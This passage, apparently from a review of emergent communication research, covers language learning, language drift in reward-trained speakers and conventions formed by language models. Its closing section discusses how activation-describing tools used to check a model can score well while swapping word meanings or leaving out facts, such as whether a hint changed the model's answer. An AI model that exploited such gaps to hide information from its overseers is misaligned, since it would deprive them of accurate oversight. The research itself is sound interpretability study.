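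This result is partly a consequence of how new scenes were scored. New scenes had no correct name, so Galke and colleagues measured whether a learner's names for them resembled its names for similar familiar scenes. A learner that faithfully follows an irregular language will score low, because the language has no pattern to extend. The comparison with people is less open to this objection. Different networks also agreed more closely on names for new scenes when the language was structured.

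Like the new listeners in the 2020 study, these networks had to learn a finished language and did better when it was compositional. Players that invent a language together can instead adjust to each other's habits. Galke and colleagues think that simulations often fail to produce compositional languages because the languages aren't under the pressure to be learnable that shaped human language.

Experiments with people suggest that this pressure isn't enough by itself. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a study in which Simon Kirby and colleagues taught people an "alien" language for moving coloured shapes and passed each person's version on to the next learner. The language began as random strings, but within a few generations it had only a few words. For example, "tuge" described everything that moved horizontally. The language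 was easy to learn and to extend to new scenes, but people couldn't use it to distinguish horizontally moving objects by shape or colour.

In a second experiment, whenever several scenes had the same name, the researchers kept only one of them for the next learner. This stopped ambiguous words from spreading by covering many scenes, and the languages developed separate parts for different properties, such as a part shared by the names of all the blue objects. Ren and colleagues' neural version of iterated learning has a similar safeguard, because the players must win games with the language before they pass it on.

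## What happens when the players already know a human language?

Players trained on human text start with a language instead of having to invent one, so the game can only change how they use it. Researchers therefore ask whether words keep their ordinary meanings when the reward depends only on winning. In a 2017 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, a speaker that had learned English labels used "dolphin" for a picture of the sea.

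### How reward changes a speaker's English

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tried to teach a speaker to play the game in English that people would understand. They used 10,000 cartoon scenes with about six English captions each. In each round, the speaker saw two scenes and described one to the listener. The captions describe each scene on its own, so a network that learns only from captions doesn't learn which details distinguish two scenes. The researchers used the game's reward to teach this.

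They compared four approaches:

- Reward only: the speaker starts with no English and learns to send up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100.
- Retraining: the speaker first learns to write captions, and REINFORCE then adjusts its weights to win the game. In one version, a penalty discourages it from moving far from its original language.
- Joint training: the speaker learns captions and the game at the same time.
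- Reranking: the speaker learns to write captions, and its weights then stay fixed. It writes 20 captions for the target, and a separate small network learns from the reward which one to send.

The reranker that did best with people scores each caption by multiplying how likely the captioner is to write it for the target by an estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading it. Suppose the captioner gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "Jenny is holding a kite" 0.4. If Mike has a hat in both scenes, a listener who reads the first caption has a 0.5 chance of picking the target, so the caption scores 0.30. If only the target has a kite, the second caption might give a 0.9 chance and score 0.36, so the speaker chooses it.

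The table gives success on pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would win half the rounds. "Fluency" is the logarithm of the probability that a separate language model assigns to the messages, so values closer to zero mean more ordinary English.

| Speaker | Success with the listener it trained with (%) | Success with people (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98 | 50 | – |
| Captions only | 77 | 78 | −8.6 |
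| Retraining | 82 | 62 | −442 |
| Retraining with penalty | 79 | 69 | −11.8 |
| Joint training, captions given little weight | 94 | 71 | −18.1 |
| Reranking, caption probability ignored | 92 | 81 | −10.2 |
| Reranking, product of the two numbers | 83 | 86 | −10.0 |

Success with the training partner poorly predicted success with people. Retraining and joint training both made the speaker better at the game than a speaker that had never played, but worse at communicating with people. Of the speakers that learned from reward, only the last did significantly better with people than the plain captioner.

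Lazaridou and colleagues use the term "language drift" for a pretrained speaker's movement away from human usage, and they distinguish three kinds. In structural drift, the speaker loses its grammar. For example, the speaker retrained without a penalty repeated the word "camping" over and over. In semantic drift, the sentence is grammatical but doesn't fit the picture. One reranker wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for the ground. To detect semantic drift, the researchers measured how likely a captioning model was to produce the message for that picture, and how many words the message shared with the human captions.

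In pragmatic drift, the sentence is grammatical and true, but the listener interprets it differently from a person. To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target. When the reward trained only the network that chose the caption, the listener succeeded 88 per cent of the time and people 92 per cent. When it also trained both players' vision networks, the listener's success rate rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88 per cent. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. The researchers suggested that the pair might have been using the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or the scene with darker pixels. If so, the players were using an English sentence much as the 2017 players used their two symbols.

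Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind to detect because checking the text alone cannot reveal it. One way to limit it is to stop the listener from adapting. The researchers trained a listener on well-chosen human captions, froze it, and used it only to give rewards. With this listener, the success rate with people rose from 81 to 86 per cent for the speaker that ignored caption probability, and from 69 to 75 per cent for the retrained speaker with a penalty. It fell from 71 to 68 per cent for the jointly trained speaker, so freezing the listener helped most speakers but not all.

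### Shorter names for familiar pictures

Some departures from ordinary English are useful. People who repeatedly describe the same pictures to each other soon shorten their descriptions, because each can rely on what the other has already understood. Pretrained models tend to keep writing full descriptions. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues trained models to shorten theirs.

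Each game had 20 rounds and four images, each of which was the target five times, and both players could see all the earlier rounds. In each round of training, the speaker wrote four descriptions, and a model acting as listener guessed the target from each one. The speaker was then trained to prefer the shortest successful description to any that were longer or had failed. For example, if descriptions of 12 and 7 words succeed and one of 4 words fails, the speaker learns to prefer the 7-word description to the other two.

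The researchers then had people play as listeners with new images. With photographs, the speaker's messages became 41 per cent shorter over a game while success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. The speaker mostly reused words from its earlier descriptions and dropped the unnecessary ones. For one tangram, it first mentioned a "triangle tail" and later left that out without confusing the listener.

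Training never compared a description with those from earlier rounds, so nothing directly rewarded the speaker for shortening its messages over time. They probably got shorter because a brief description succeeds more often once the listener has seen a longer one. Training for success and training for brevity both mattered. A speaker trained only to succeed made its messages 7 per cent longer over a game. In tests with another model as listener, a speaker trained only to be brief did little better than chance.

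People also responded faster to the speaker trained on both success and length than to the one trained on success alone. This is good evidence that its short names were still understandable, at least to people who had seen the earlier rounds.

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, instructed existing models, including GPT-4o, to play without further training. Both players could see the same ten candidates. When describing flags, GPT-4o players won 78 per cent of rounds with a one-word limit and 97 per cent with a 100-word limit. Under the one-word limit, GPT-4o invented 46 per cent of its words for flags, such as "blorple", and 14 per cent of its words for photographs, such as "Surfdog". A listener can work out "Surfdog" from English, but English offers few clues to the meaning of "blorple". GPT-4o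 almost never invented words when the limit was two or more.

The researchers then told the speaker to create a compact language for the images before describing one. With descriptions of about ten characters, success on flags rose from 79 to 89 per cent. These languages contained new words at every length, and a listener that didn't know about the special language did 10 to 15 percentage points worse on flags. In one version of the experiment, the listener received the speaker's word list in advance, and the character count excludes that list. The reduction in length is therefore clearest when the players use the same list for many rounds.

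### Learning a made-up language from the prompt

Researchers can also give language models words that mean nothing in English. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, adapted a human laboratory experiment for Llama 3 70B, an open language model. The 27 objects varied in shape, colour and number, and each began with a random name such as "watopo". The model learned 15 of the names from its prompt. Two copies then took turns as speaker and listener, with four distractors per round, and each name a speaker produced replaced the object's old one.

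Given an object, the model picked out the correct name 97 per cent of the time, but it wrote the name correctly only 45 per cent of the time, even though the answer was in its prompt. These errors gave the languages some variation before the game began. Over four rounds of play, topographic similarity rose and the names reused more of the same parts. The languages became easier to learn when the researchers passed them on to new pairs, but some ended up with too few distinct names.

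The experiment's design partly explains the rise in structure. During play, the prompt left out the current object's name, so the speaker had to infer one from the names of other objects, whereas a person who remembers an irregular name can keep using it.

Following up on this work, *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. All three kinds of pairs developed vocabularies they could use reliably. The models' vocabularies differed subtly from the people's, and mixed pairs' vocabularies were closer to the people's than to the models'. A human partner may therefore keep a model's language closer to human usage, as the frozen listener did in the 2020 experiment.

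In other experiments, models have had to build a code from bare symbols. *From Signals to Structure* used the eight objects of the opening example, with GPT-5.4-mini in both roles. Both players could see the candidates and learned the right answer after each round. With 27 possible messages, players that saw only the last 20 rounds won 66 per cent of late rounds. Three quarters of the objects shared a message with another object, but the players could still win because the listener used the four candidates to work out which object was meant. Players that also kept private notes did better as the number of possible messages grew, and won 87 per cent of late rounds with 25 messages.

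In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) used GLM-5 as the speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the listener. Both models' weights stayed fixed, and a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each player's instructions after reading that player's record of wins and losses. There were 4,096 objects, each a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, and 4,096 possible messages, each a string of 12 symbols from an alphabet of two. When the listener chose among eight candidates, the players won 90.6 per cent of rounds with objects they had never seen. A listener that used only the fact that repeated letters produce repeated symbols would win 58.9 per cent.

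Both players' instructions ended up with the same code, which numbered the letters in order and wrote each number in binary, so the players drew on a system that people had already invented. Claude may also have contributed to their agreement because it rewrote both players' instructions, although it did so separately and without seeing the other side's rounds. The game still mattered, because success was only 45.1 per cent when the players had no record of recent rounds during training.

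In a harder game, messages were one symbol too short to give each letter its own block. The players had to treat the whole object as a number in base six, and they won only 11.2 per cent of rounds with 20 candidates, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The listener could do the arithmetic, since it won 96.8 per cent when the researchers gave it the speaker's rule. It couldn't work out the rule itself because its record of 19 rounds contained only about one win on average. Some runs succeeded after Anand and colleagues penalised the speaker for reusing messages, kept wins in the listener's record for longer and trained the speaker first.

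### Descriptions of a model's activations

Denamganaï treats a tool called a natural language autoencoder as a reconstruction game. Its describer writes an English description of an activation, the list of numbers at one point inside the model under study. Its reconstructor turns the text back into numbers.

A person who uses the tool to check on a model plays a discrimination game instead, reading the description and deciding which of several statements about the model is true. The describer has never trained on this game or seen the statements.

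An example shows why a high reconstruction score is no guide to what the words mean to that person. Suppose the describer swapped "trademark" and "copyright" in every text, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructor would produce exactly the same numbers as before, but a person would misunderstand every text that contained either word. In general, if D is the describer, R the reconstructor and σ any consistent relabelling of texts that one can reverse, then

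(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ D) = R ∘ D

The relabelling cancels out. Ben Zion and colleagues' theorem that good reconstruction languages give similar objects the same message doesn't rule this out, because the swapped language groups objects in the same way.

The proof shows that a score can't rule out swapped words, but it doesn't show that real describers swap them. Real describers first learn from ordinary English explanations, so a wholesale swap is unlikely. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that found a similar problem. They first trained a describer on implausible explanations, and it and its partner reconstructed the activations almost as well as the standard pair, explaining 68 per cent of the variance compared with 70 per cent. Judges found 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the standard describer.

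Denamganaï then tested how much readers learn from the descriptions, using Qwen2.5-7B with 96 conversations and Gemma-3-12B with 93. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true statements about matters such as the topic or the user's request. It then changed one or two claims in each to produce up to eight false versions, for example by replacing "reality-shifting" with "time-traveling". Another language model stood in for the human reader and picked the statement that best fitted the description.

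The score is the share of false statements that the reader ranks below the true one. A reader can sometimes spot the true statement from its wording alone, so Denamganaï repeated each test with the description of a different conversation and used that score as the floor. The gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right description covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the reader scored 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, which gives a gain of 0.052/0.437, or 12 per cent.

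| Task | What the reader used | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell which conversation a statement is about | description or activation, Qwen | 58 to 74 |
| Tell the true statement from close false ones | description, Qwen | 12 |
| Tell the true statement from close false ones | description, Gemma | about 25 |
| Tell the true statement from close false ones | transcript of the conversation | 92 to 100 |

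The first row covers several kinds of reader, including some that used a reconstructor to compare statements with the description or activation. The other rows are for the language-model reader. The descriptions thus conveyed roughly what a conversation was about, but few of the details that would expose a false statement. Qwen's 12 per cent gain stayed about the same when Denamganaï rephrased the true statements, so the readers' results did not depend only on wording. Private codes between the describer and its partner did not explain the failure either.

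The high figure for the transcript is partly a result of the test's design, because a model that read the transcript had already removed any false statement it couldn't distinguish from the true one. The more important uncertainty is where the details were lost. Each description comes from a single activation near the end of a conversation, which may not hold many details in a readable form. Denamganaï tested Gemma with an "Activation Oracle", which is trained to answer questions about activations rather than reconstruct them, and it gave a gain of only 19 per cent. Although the test used this method outside its usual conditions, the result suggests that reconstruction training alone doesn't explain the loss.

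A further experiment tested a fact that the activation did contain. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes after a hint such as a professor's supposed opinion. Denamganaï asked the same questions without the hint to see whether it had changed the answer. This couldn't be determined from the transcript, because a model gave the same reply whether it followed the hint or already agreed with it. A simple classifier trained on the activations could often tell the two cases apart. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little from them about its effect. A describer can probably leave out such a fact and lose almost none of its score if the fact changes only a small part of the activation.
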